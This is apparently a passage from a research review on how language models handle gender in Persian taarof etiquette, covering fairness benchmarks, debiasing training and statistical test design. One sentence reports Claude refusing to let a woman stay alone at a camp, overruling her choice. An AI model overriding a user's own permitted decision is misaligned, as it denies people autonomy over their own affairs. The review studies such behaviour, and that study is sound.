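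For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues collected real programming requests from 15 men and 13 women. The women hedged more, but both groups preferred indirect requests. A classifier trained on these requests identified the writer's gender in 62 percent of new requests, barely better than the 58 percent from always guessing "man". In a separate test, prompts with stereotypically feminine adjectives led models to write longer code that was no less correct. The direction of a style effect may therefore depend on the task.

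The sign-off names are the best evidence that the models were not reacting to gender. If GPT-4 wrote more simply because hedging made the user seem like a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too. A model can also respond to wording without inferring who wrote it. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2, an open model, gave different advice when prompts were in African American English, even though it never identified their writers as Black.

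Mirroring may cause the difference in replies, and disparate impact may result from it, so the two are compatible. But a study that varies only hedging measures the effect of hedging. To call this a gender effect, researchers also need evidence that women and men in the same situation hedge differently enough to receive different replies.

### Languages in which polite forms suggest gender

English hedges are only a weak clue to gender, but some languages have much stronger stylistic clues. In Japanese, a researcher could write the same request with the soft ending *-wa* of "women's language" or with a blunt masculine ending. Either ending would signal gender almost as clearly as a label. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Its results would need careful interpretation. Speech levels in Japanese and Korean also have gender associations, but a polite request usually calls for a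 polite reply, so a model would often be correct to mirror the user's level of politeness.

Hindi offers a cleaner test because many first-person verbs show the speaker's gender without changing the level of politeness. For "I do", a woman says *kartī hūn* and a man says *kartā hūn*. Changing this ending would flip the speaker's gender far less conspicuously than stating "I am a woman".

Persian verbs do not mark gender, but some taarof phrases may suggest it. In Pourmohammadi's recorded conversations, almost everyone who said *salamat bashid* ("be healthy") was a man. A researcher could have a shopkeeper of unstated gender use either this phrase or *mamnoon* ("thank you"), which women used more in one of the conversations, and compare the model's replies. But the wording of an offer also helps an Iranian listener judge whether it is sincere. If one phrase made an offer sound more like a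 ritual, a model might be right to refuse it more firmly, whatever gender it assumed the shopkeeper to be.

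## Telling cultural knowledge from stereotype

In a formal Persian letter, a model should distinguish between *sarkār*, a respectful "you" used mainly for women, and *janāb-e āli*, its counterpart for men. But the rule about tea is the same for both, so a model that refused tea from women and accepted it from men would be making a mistake. Because the correct gender gap is zero for some customs and not for others, the size of a gap alone cannot show whether a model's behavior reflects cultural knowledge or stereotype.

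### Tests that reward ignoring gender

Most tests of fairness in language models would miss the mistake in the letter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and report that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. However, their table counts 40 parts, because three benchmarks have parts of two different kinds. Counting each benchmark once gives 30 out of 37, or about four in five.

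Convenience explains much of this. Anyone can change "man" to "woman" and check whether the output changes, but deciding whether the output should have changed takes knowledge of the subject.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A descriptive test is about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. A normative test depends on a value that its creators should state, such as that equally qualified people should have the same chance of a loan. A correlation test doesn't specify whether the model should go by facts or values. For example, a model might complete "The woman worked as" with "a nurse" more often than it does "The man worked as". The completion could be a description of the labour market or a view about women's work, and the prompt doesn't specify which the researcher wanted.

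A question about a rule can also be descriptive. One of the descriptive sets covers American law, including whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may consider only Reform Jews. The correct answer depends on what the law permits, not on whether the law is just. Someone can likewise explain correctly what taarof requires of a guest and still think the custom is a waste of time. What Iranians do, what their rules of courtesy require and whether those rules are good are separate questions.

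### Two scores for noticing differences

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer picks out one group. In the other half, the correct answer is that the groups do not differ. Call the first half the difference questions and the second half the sameness questions, and count the answers like this:

| | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Says there is no difference |
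|---|---|---|---|
| Difference questions (group 1 is correct) | A | B | C |
| Sameness questions ("no difference" is correct) | D | E | F |

The two scores are:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. CtxtAware falls when the model reports differences that do not exist. Random guessing scores about a third on each.

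Suppose a researcher wrote 100 difference questions and 100 sameness questions about women and men in Iran. Three invented models might score as follows:

| Model's habit | A | B | C | D + E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always ignores gender | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Always finds a difference | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Usually tells the cases apart | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

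The model that almost always ignores gender gets a perfect CtxtAware score, so neither score is very informative without the other. Both scores also count B and C the same, so a model that reverses a real difference is penalized no more than one that misses it.

All 110 gender pairs in the taarof experiment are sameness questions, because the researchers recorded one expected response for both sexes. A model that ignored gender would show no gender gap and look ideal, even if it addressed women as *janāb-e āli*, an honorific used for men.

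Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o, which showed a significant gender gap in taarof, scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. In January 2025, the researchers asked Claude whether the US army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that the standards were now the same for both, which the researchers say was legally inaccurate.

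Prompts that did the opposite, encouraging models to recognise differences between groups, raised DiffAware on the questions about values but generally lowered CtxtAware. So a line such as "do not stereotype" in a taarof prompt might shrink the gender gap but also make the model use the wrong forms of address.

These scores don't measure what current models know about Iran. All ten models are old, the questions mostly reflect American or Western norms, and the results combine gender with race and religion.

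### Who is likely, and who should

Wang and colleagues used different questions for facts and for values. Bhargava and colleagues instead asked both kinds of question about each of the 697 matched pairs in their 2026 benchmark. In one scenario, a pharmacy chain is choosing between two pharmacists with identical qualifications, a younger white woman and an older Black woman. One prompt asks which of them will most likely get an interview. The other tells the model that it is making the decision and asks which of them should get the interview.

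By the researchers' standard, "should" calls for an equal verdict. "Likely" may not, because real employers discriminate. They measure how well a model separates the two questions by subtraction:

separation = share of equal verdicts for "should" − share of equal verdicts for "likely"

A model that always gives equal verdicts scores 0, and so does one that never does. The highest possible score is 1, for a model that always predicts a difference and never acts on it. The table gives approximate averages over the six areas of life in the benchmark:

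| Model | Equal for "should" | Equal for "likely" | Separation | Separation without "You must select one candidate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 18% | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 22% | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 26% | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | −0.14 | +0.02 |

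The two Claude models usually predicted unequal treatment but usually did not treat people unequally themselves. GPT-5.5 rarely predicted it. In all 150 hiring scenarios, it expected the two candidates to do equally well, although decades of audits like the one with Emily and Lakisha have found otherwise. Its negative score comes largely from an instruction in the hiring and housing prompts to select one candidate. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in all of those decisions.

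The separation score does not show whether a prediction is correct. In education, three of the models more often predicted that the disadvantaged applicant would do better, and the score treats this the same as predicting the reverse. This matters a great deal for taarof because, if Iranians treat women and men alike in some scene, "no difference" is the right answer to both questions, and a well-informed model should get a separation of zero.

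The wording of the question also affects the scores. In a test with shorter prompts and 20 scenarios from each area, the researchers removed single words. Removing "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still told the model that it was the sole decision-maker. Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06. The prompt still began "In the real world", but "what does each get?" is easily mistaken for a request to decide. Adding names to the candidates in the full-length prompts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.55 to 0.44.

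Reversing the order of the candidates moved the average separation scores by at most 0.15 and left the ranking of the models unchanged, but it had a far larger effect on whom the models chose. The researchers scored choices from +1 (always the privileged candidate) to −1 (always the other one). In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when that candidate came second. Half the sum of these scores, about −0.11, is its preference between the groups, and half the difference, 0.80, is its preference for whoever came first. Its apparent strong favouritism towards privileged candidates was almost entirely an effect of the order in which the candidates were listed.

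A taarof role-play has only one user, so there is no list to rank. But the same problem would arise if a researcher asked a model whether an Iranian would insist harder with a woman or a man.

### The restaurant bill, asked three ways

Take the taarof scene in which GPT-4o, playing a friend, would not let a woman pay for dinner because the man customarily does. A researcher could learn more by asking about this scene in three ways, each time with a woman and with a man making the offer:

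- What would most Iranians do in the friend's place?
- What does Iranian courtesy require the friend to do?
- You are the friend. What do you say next?

The taarof researchers used only role-play, which leaves unclear whether the model should respond as people actually behave or as courtesy requires. A screenwriter may want realistic behaviour and a student preparing for a trip may want the polite reply, but both could type the same prompt.

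A model with accurate knowledge of how Iranians behave can still show a gender gap in role-play that is much too small or much too large, because a single line of dialogue cannot express a percentage. Suppose that 80 percent of Iranians would insist on paying when a woman offers to pay, and 60 percent when a man does. A model that insisted at those rates would show the true gap of 20 points. A model that always gave the most typical reply would insist every time with both, and show no gap. If the true rates were 60 and 40 percent, the second model would always insist with women and never with men, and show a gap of 100 points instead of 20.

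Comparing the answers to all three questions would narrow down the explanation:

| Behaviour | Courtesy | In role | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Differs | The model uses a gender rule in role that it does not attribute to Iran |
| Differs | Same | Differs | It separates habit from rule, and acts out the habit |
| Differs | Same | Same | It separates habit from rule, and follows the rule |
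| Differs | Differs | Differs | It treats the gender difference as part of Iranian courtesy |
| Same | Same | Same | Gender has no effect here, or the model answers "no difference" to everything |

("Same" and "differs" compare the woman's version with the man's.)

A gender gap that appears in the role-play but not in the other two answers is the clearest warning of a stereotype, but it isn't proof. The direct questions make the purpose of the test obvious, and developers train models to avoid sweeping statements about women and men. The direct answers might therefore show no gap even where Iranians would readily confirm one, in which case the role-play would be more accurate. Models have similarly changed correct answers about occupations after an instruction to be unbiased.

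When all three answers show no difference, a researcher can ask about a custom that certainly depends on gender, such as the choice between *sarkār* and *janāb-e āli*. GPT-5.5's record on the hiring questions shows why this check is useful.

The remaining patterns depend on facts about Iran. A model that describes Iranian men as insisting harder with women is right only if they do. The studies of Iranian speakers make such a difference plausible, but they did not measure it for restaurant bills. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the scene belongs with the difference questions or the sameness questions, so DiffAware and CtxtAware cannot be used to score it.

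### What models know about other countries' norms

The best recent evidence casts doubt on using a model's own account of Iranian behaviour in place of the missing survey. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviour was in 150 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. The researchers then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

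Within a society, the models were generally good at estimating which behaviours people find acceptable, and their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at estimating how societies differ. The differences they estimated were, on average, 43 to 49 percent as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33.

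The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's estimates for kissing correlated with the survey at 0.62 across societies. The correlation was only 0.07 for talking and 0.12 for bargaining, the surveyed behaviour closest to a taarof scene. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity than in ordinary conduct. If so, a model may have learned more about Iranian rules for contact between women and men than about who pays for popcorn, and may apply those rules in situations they don't govern. GPT-4o's refusal to share a female colleague's lunch would fit this explanation, but the survey did not test the explanation, and the survey averages combine women's and men's ratings.

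Asking in the local language helped a little. The researchers repeated the task with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, including Iran in Persian. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the answers showed between 22 and 69 percent of the variation that had been missing. Some of that new variation was wrong, and for Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the differences added by using each country's language matched the survey better in only two of the four models. No model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Persian prompts greatly improved the taarof scores, but on this evidence they would not necessarily give a more accurate picture of how Iranians treat women and men.

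When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, gave ratings slightly closer to its estimates for Australia. The taarof prompts name Iran, but a model with little knowledge of Iranian restaurants may still rely on a similar default. This might be why some replies resembled those of volunteers with no Iranian background.

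The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of the participants in an average society were students. This probably does not explain the poor results, since the students' averages were almost identical to everyone's, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically hardly improved its estimates. The survey also measured what people consider appropriate, which is closer to what courtesy requires than to what people do when the bill arrives.

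### Training a model to ignore gender only when it is irrelevant

If Iranians confirmed that some of the taarof gap was unjustified, developers would want to remove that part and keep the correct forms of address. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, attempted something similar with requests in English. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, and sorted them by whether the difference should matter:

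| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should be equivalent | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| The answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

After further training on conversations that did not mention people, a small model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. Reinforcement learning then made it more helpful but less even-handed. In this standard method, a second program, the reward model, scores replies, and the model learns to produce replies that score well.

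The reward model was partly responsible. Demir and colleagues gave it identical replies, once as answers to a man and once as answers to a woman, and it scored the answer to the man higher in 74 percent of cases. The advantage was 0.38 points for replies the model had originally written for a man, but only 0.09 for those it had written for a woman. This difference matters because training compares only replies to the same prompt, so a constant preference would do no harm. The reward model was scoring replies slightly higher when they suited the gender in the prompt, even when they contained no gendered words, and training taught the model to write such replies.

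Their most successful remedy compares replies under one prompt. Let *x* be the woman's prompt, *y* a reply to it and *y*′ a reply to the man's prompt. Let τ(*y*′) be that second reply after a program has changed "he" to "she" and so on, and let *r* be the reward. The gap is:

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − average *r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))

Both averages use the woman's prompt, so any general preference for men's prompts cancels out. The training penalises the square of the gap between the averages, and of the matching gap under the man's prompt, while still rewarding good replies. This slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it, with little loss of helpfulness.

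A simpler remedy was to push the model towards predicting the same next word for both prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well in free writing. In one example, the model described a male change management executive mostly in general terms, but gave his female counterpart a section headed "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" and said that women have "better listening skills". The taarof gap was also found in free replies, so a good multiple-choice result would not show that the gap had disappeared.

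The differences that should remain were only partly preserved. In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only to pairs whose answers should be equivalent. Where the answers should differ, three model judges rated the replies about as highly as before reinforcement learning, while ordinary training had made them worse. But on questions from the difference-awareness benchmark, the main remedy led to fewer correct answers about real differences than ordinary training did. The judges agreed with one another only modestly, so their ratings do not outweigh that loss.

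Using this method for taarof would raise further problems. The penalty responds only to differences in reward. Suppose a model politely declines a woman's offer of lunch but accepts a man's just as politely. A reward model that doesn't account for taarof might score the two replies equally, and the penalty would then be zero. The method could also equalize treatment without making the model any better at taarof, since lowering GPT-4o's score with women to match its score with men would close the gap.

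Someone would also have to label each scene by whether gender should matter in it. Demir and colleagues developed their labelling policy with experts and had a language model apply it, and they acknowledge that such labels are contestable. For taarof, only people who know the custom could say whether gender should matter in a dinner invitation between neighbours, as it does in the blind date, or not, as in the cooking instructions.

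### Should a model copy an unequal custom?

Suppose a good survey showed that Iranian men insist harder on paying when the other person is a woman, and that many of them think a woman should not have to pay. A model that behaved the same way would be accurate, but people who accept the survey's findings could still disagree about whether a model should behave that way.

One argument for copying the custom is that learners need to know what they will meet. A woman who has practised only a gender-neutral version of taarof may go to Tehran, find that a male colleague will not let her pay, and conclude that he doubts she can afford it. Another argument is that a developer who removes a difference because it looks sexist is replacing Iranians' values with someone else's. The "neutral" version may simply be American, since models drift towards their representation of the United States when no country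 is named. More generally, Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring group differences can make existing inequality harder to recognise. A model that denies that Iranians treat women and men differently cannot help a woman who wants to object to that treatment.

The main argument against copying a custom is that it rarely has everyone's consent. In Pourmohammadi's questionnaire, Iranian women liked taarof much less than men did. A model that follows the majority's habit favors one side in a disagreement among Iranians, across a great many conversations. Some habits also limit what people can do. When Claude refused to let a woman stay alone at the camp, it overruled her choice, even if most Iranian men would have done the same.

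Political philosophy does not settle the matter. John Rawls held that inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to those who are worst off, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that this might mean favouring the disadvantaged candidate when two are otherwise equal. A job clearly benefits the person who gets it, but it is less clear who benefits when one person pays a restaurant bill. A woman whose friend insists on paying saves the price of a dinner. But in taarof, the person who pays gains standing by appearing generous, and a woman whom men never allow to pay never gets that chance.

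Much of the disagreement disappears when a user asks for an explanation. A model can tell her that taarof requires anyone to insist on paying, and that some men will insist because she is a woman, without approving of their reason. Role-play is harder because the model can't add an explanation while speaking as a character in a restaurant. If the user's purpose is clear, the model should follow it, so the screenwriter can have a man who refuses to let women pay. If the purpose is unclear, following the shared rule seems the better default for taarof, because insisting on the bill is correct with a woman or a man, and nobody has measured how many Iranians would give gender as their reason.

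That default should not extend to every custom. Using *sarkār* for a woman is well documented and puts her at no obvious disadvantage, so a model has little reason to avoid it. The norm that a wife needs her husband's permission to travel abroad plainly disadvantages women. A model need not defend that norm, but one that gets it wrong, as GPT-4o did, could badly mislead a woman planning to leave Iran.

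## How to build a sounder test

A better test of taarof could borrow different strengths from several of the main experiments on gender in politeness, blame and style.

| Experiment | What changed | Whose gender | Items | Yardstick | Repeated answers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues (taarof) | "Woman" or "man", or a gender added to a role | The addressee's, sometimes the speaker's | 110 pairs | One expected response for both sexes | Apparently none | GPT-4, with gender visible |
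| Steinborn and colleagues (speech levels) | Politeness of the verb | The quoted speaker's | 4,260 Japanese and 3,852 Korean sentences | None | Not needed | Probabilities of "he" and "she" |
| Mukherjee and colleagues (honorifics) | Description of a person | The person described | 1,000 or 10,000 people per language | Usage on Wikipedia | Five, majority result | GPT-4o |
| Si and colleagues (blame) | "I am a woman" or "I am a man" | The narrator's and, in couples, the partner's | 1,298 pairs | Equal treatment | None | Gemini 3 Pro, with gender visible |
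| Sharma and colleagues (blame) | Gendered words throughout a post | The narrator's and the counterpart's, separately | 11,270 posts, four versions each | Equal treatment | Five, for 150 posts | The model's own verdict |
| Van Koevering and Field (style) | Hedges and similar habits | The user's, only implied | 427 requests, two versions each | Equal treatment | Whole experiment repeated with names | Automatic measures of the text |

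None of these experiments had people from the culture answer both gender versions of the same items. Wikipedia is the closest to a human baseline, but its editors were writing about different women and men, not matched pairs. Most of the researchers also collected only one reply per prompt, and when replies needed interpreting, they used another model for most of it.

The designs differ most in how they handle the second person in a scene. Only Sharma and colleagues varied both people's genders independently. Si and colleagues added gender only after finishing each story. The taarof experiment is by far the smallest, but it is the only one about a ritual in which researchers can write down the correct reply in advance. A sounder test would therefore keep its scenarios and rebuild the rest of the experiment.

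### One invitation in five versions

In one of the benchmark's scenarios, two neighbours meet in a park and one invites the other to dinner. A revised prompt could read: "We are neighbours in Tehran, both teachers and both about 40. We meet in the park on a Friday morning, and I say: Why don't you come to my house for dinner tonight?" The prompt uses Friday instead of the benchmark's Sunday because Friday is the day off in Iran. Stating the ages and jobs keeps the model from responding as if, say, one version involved an elderly woman and the other a young man.

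Four versions add a gender for each person, and a fifth adds none. The refusal rates here are invented:

| Added to the prompt | Replies that decline at first |
|---|---|
| "You are a woman and I am a woman." | 60% |
| "You are a woman and I am a man." | 80% |
| "You are a man and I am a woman." | 80% |
| "You are a man and I am a man." | 60% |
| Nothing | 75% |

This invented model is more formal with the opposite sex but doesn't treat women differently overall. When it plays a man, it declines women's invitations 20 percentage points more often than men's, and when it plays a woman, it declines men's invitations 20 points more often than women's, so the average effect of the other person's gender is zero. A researcher who left the model's gender unstated would probably miss this pattern, because the model would often default to playing a man.

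Mentioning gender may itself change the reply, and the version without genders helps to show whether it does. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* describes a test in which six open models read sentences such as "There is a person with a moustache" and predicted the next pronoun. When the prompt openly raised gender, the models generally shifted from "he" towards "they". Small edits of this kind to two published bias tests changed their results, and sometimes reversed them.

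The same work suggests borrowing filler items from psychology, where researchers hide a study's purpose among unrelated questions. Separate filler questions would not help if each conversation with the model starts afresh, because they would never appear alongside the test question. The distracting details then have to be in the scene itself, which is another reason to mention the neighbours' jobs and ages.

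A native speaker should then write the scene in Persian instead of translating it word for word. The labels for the man and the woman should be equally polite. *Zan* is the plain word for a woman and *khānom* the polite one, so pairing *khānom* with *mard*, the plain word for a man, would make the woman's version more respectful even before the dialogue begins. If the gender gap differed between the languages, that would also show that an English test was a poor guide to how the model treats Persian speakers.

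### Pairs with a known answer

A test also needs some pairs for which the right result is already clear.

| Control | What changes | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| A formal letter in Persian | The recipient's gender | *Sarkār* for a woman, *janāb-e āli* for a man |
| A cooking instructor asks a student to taste a cake | The instructor's gender | Taste it either way |
| The dinner invitation with names | Maryam becomes Zahra | No systematic difference |

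The letter scenario would detect a model that ignores gender everywhere, and the cake scenario would detect one that turns down women's offers indiscriminately. Changing Maryam to Zahra keeps the gender the same, so any difference in the responses must come from the names themselves or from chance.

Researchers have already used same-gender swaps in other fields. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, includes a comparison in which one Black woman's name replaces another, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, built the idea into their measure of bias. They gave older models passages from novels and tested whether the models could work out whom a pronoun referred to. In some versions they exchanged two names of the same gender, and in others they changed the characters' genders. Their measure is:

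bias = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within a gender

Inconsistency is the share of comparisons in which a model gets one version of a scenario right and the other wrong. The test should measure it once when the characters' gender changes and again when only their names change, then subtract the second figure from the first to remove the effect of changing names.

This measure can also reveal gender effects that an average hides. One model, BERT-large, was right 72.6 percent of the time about men and 72.1 percent about women, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet its answers changed significantly more often when the characters' gender changed than when only their names did. It did better with men in some passages and with women in others, and these differences largely cancelled out. A taarof test should report average accuracy for each gender, to show which one the model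 favours overall, along with how often its answers change when the gender does.

### Several ways of saying the same thing

A single wording can give a misleading result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took templates from published bias tests and reworded them without materially changing their meaning. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" became "She is feeling angry due to the situation".

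For a program that rates how positive a sentence is, they wrote 40 new versions of seven templates. Thirteen led to a different conclusion about gender bias:

| Change in conclusion | Number of new versions |
|---|---|
| From favouring men to no significant bias | 9 |
| From no significant bias to favouring men | 3 |
| From favouring men to favouring women | 1 |

Twelve of the 13 changes involve a result gaining or losing statistical significance, which can happen even when the size of a bias hardly changes. Other results are stronger evidence that wording affects measured bias. In a test of logical inference, changing a sentence from active to passive moved the gender gap from −0.114 to +0.175. In a fill-in-the-blank test, a model associated 22 percent of positive traits more strongly with men when the sentence used "is", 67 percent when it used "was", and 6 percent when it used "can be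 described as".

All of these results come from RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and current chatbots may give more consistent results. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate particular places with women or men, also found that the wording of a prompt affected the results. But every model remained significantly biased, and rewording had little effect on the places where the bias was significant. The effect of wording is a reason to test more widely, but it does not show that every measured bias is an accident.

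For the dinner invitation, four wordings would be a reasonable start. The neighbour might say "Come and eat with us tonight" or "You must have dinner at my place this evening". Native speakers would have to check each one, because "you must" may sound more insistent and call for a different reply. Every wording should appear in all five versions, and researchers should publish the gap for each wording as well as the average. An average gap of 10 points is much more convincing if the gaps for individual wordings range from 8 to 12 than if they range from −15 to 35.

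### How much difference is just noise?

Because replies vary by chance, a woman's version and a man's would sometimes differ even if gender had no effect. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, developed a way to measure this. They gave models sentences such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" and the same sentence about Jane, and collected many continuations of each. A program rewrote John's continuations to be about Jane, so that names and pronouns could not themselves create a difference. The researchers then calculated:

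F = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

Here *B* is the average difference between a rewritten John text and a Jane text. *V*₁ is the average difference between two rewritten John texts, and *V*₂ is the same for two Jane texts. If *F* is close to 1, texts from different groups differ no more than texts from the same group.

Without the comparison, GPT-2 would look extremely biased. On a scale where 100 means that two texts have no words in common, its John and Jane texts differed by 85.8 on average. But two John texts differed by 85.3 and two Jane texts by 85.9, so *F* was 1.00. The largest *F*, for the emotional tone of texts by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was only 1.09, although that difference was statistically significant.

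The same calculation works for taarof if the difference between two replies is 1 when one passes and the other fails, and 0 otherwise. Here are two invented models answering the dinner invitation:

| | No gender effect | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate when a woman invites | 70% | 80% |
| Pass rate when a man invites | 70% | 60% |
| Replies to different versions disagree (*B*) | 42% | 44% |
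| Two replies to a woman disagree | 42% | 32% |
| Two replies to a man disagree | 42% | 48% |
| *F* | 1.00 | 1.26 |

A 20-point gender gap raises the disagreement between versions by only 2 points. The gender effect is much easier to detect from the direction of the disagreements. In the model with the gap, 32 percent of comparisons pass only for the woman and 12 percent pass only for the man, while in the other model each figure is 21 percent. *F* also doesn't show which gender is favored, so researchers would need the ordinary gender gap as well.

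Repeating a prompt measures the noise from random word choice, but a model may also react to any change in the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore compared gender changes with harmless paraphrases. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender altered 14.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1 percent, so there was little sign that the model was especially sensitive to gender. When they reanalysed the earlier version of the medical experiment that changed patients' gender and tone, only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than that of a paraphrase of similar length. This weakens that experiment's evidence that models respond specifically to gender or to an anxious tone.

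However, equal rates of change would not rule out a gender effect in taarof, because the changes caused by gender might mostly favour women. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the direction of changes separately. When they did, they found a small but clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

### How many scenarios

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the size of the gap and on how many pairs are discordant. For McNemar's test, the usual formula is:

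n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

In this formula, *n* is the number of pairs, *d* is the share that are discordant and *g* is the gender gap. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a gap when there is none, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

If 30 percent of pairs are discordant, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 233 pairs:

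[1.96√0.30 + 0.84√(0.30 − 0.01)]² / 0.01 ≈ 233

Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 940 pairs, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. At the same rate of discordance, the 110 pairs in the taarof experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 14.5 points or more. If GPT-4o's true gap was the observed 12.7 points, the researchers had roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant gap in the other three models is therefore weak evidence that they treat women and men alike.

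If the pairs come in families of three rewrites and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, researchers need twice as many pairs as they would if every pair were independent. The benchmark has only about 105 handwritten scenarios that call for taarof, so researchers would have to write many more to get 233 independent pairs.

An easier solution is to collect several replies to each version of a scenario. Suppose that the true gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 22 points. In the example with a 10-point gap, the variance of a pair's result is 0.29, of which about 0.05 comes from real differences between scenarios and 0.24 from chance in the replies. Averaging five replies to each version cuts the chance part to about 0.05 and the total to about 0.10, so 77 scenarios give about the same precision as 233 with single replies. Adding more replies helps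 less and less, because it reduces only the chance part and cannot make up for having too few scenarios.

With five versions, four wordings, two languages and five replies each, every scenario produces 200 replies, so 100 scenarios produce 20,000. Collecting that many is feasible with a model, but it creates many chances for false alarms. If researchers test five models on each of 12 topics, they make 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant by chance. They should choose the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

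Young and Matthews (2026) followed several of these practices in a medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They used two names for each combination of race and sex, measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt, and used the same random seed (a number that fixes a model's random choices) for both patients in a comparison. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. They also reported how large a difference they could have missed, which in their smaller study was about 20 percentage points for decisions about strong painkillers.

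### The excess gap

None of this can show whether a gap is a mistake, because Iranians may have one too. The most useful measure is therefore the excess gap:

excess gap = model's gender gap − native speakers' gender gap on the same pairs

A positive result means that the model favours women more than Iranians do. A negative result means that it favours them less, even if it still favours them. Suppose researchers obtained these results, all invented:

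| | Woman invites | Man invites | Gender gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 4 points |
| Native speakers | 84% | 78% | 6 points | 3 points |

The excess gap is 9 points. It is more uncertain than either gap alone because errors in both contribute to it. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 19. So the model clearly has a gender gap, but it may be no larger than the human one.

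More replies from the model would help only up to a point, because the excess gap also depends on the human answers. With a human standard error of 3 points, cutting the model's from 4 points to 1 would still leave the excess gap with a standard error of 3.2 points. Reaching that human standard error would take about 680 answers, or 23 people answering 30 scenes each, and more if people or scenes vary widely. The benchmark's 11 native speakers each answered about 21 scenes that call for taarof. Even if women and men had been equally common in those scenes, the standard error of the human gap would have been about 5 points.

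Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by calculating the excess gap for each scenario before averaging. This would cancel out differences between scenarios that Iranians and the model share, such as a larger gap over restaurant bills than over compliments.

Each native speaker should see only one version of each scene, so that they don't guess the purpose of the test. If researchers assign the versions at random, they can test experimentally whether people treat women and men differently. The effect of the speaker's gender is harder to test, because the same person cannot answer as both a woman and a man. Women would have to answer the scenes with a female speaker and men those with a male speaker, so any difference between the groups might partly reflect their age or education.

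*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate survey respondents, makes a similar comparison. It changes one detail of a respondent's profile, such as gender, and reports the resulting shift on the same scale as the difference between real groups of people. It notes that a common alternative, dividing a model's average shift by how much the shift varies, can make a tiny effect look large if the model shifts every respondent by the same small amount. Reporting gender effects in taarof in percentage points avoids this problem.

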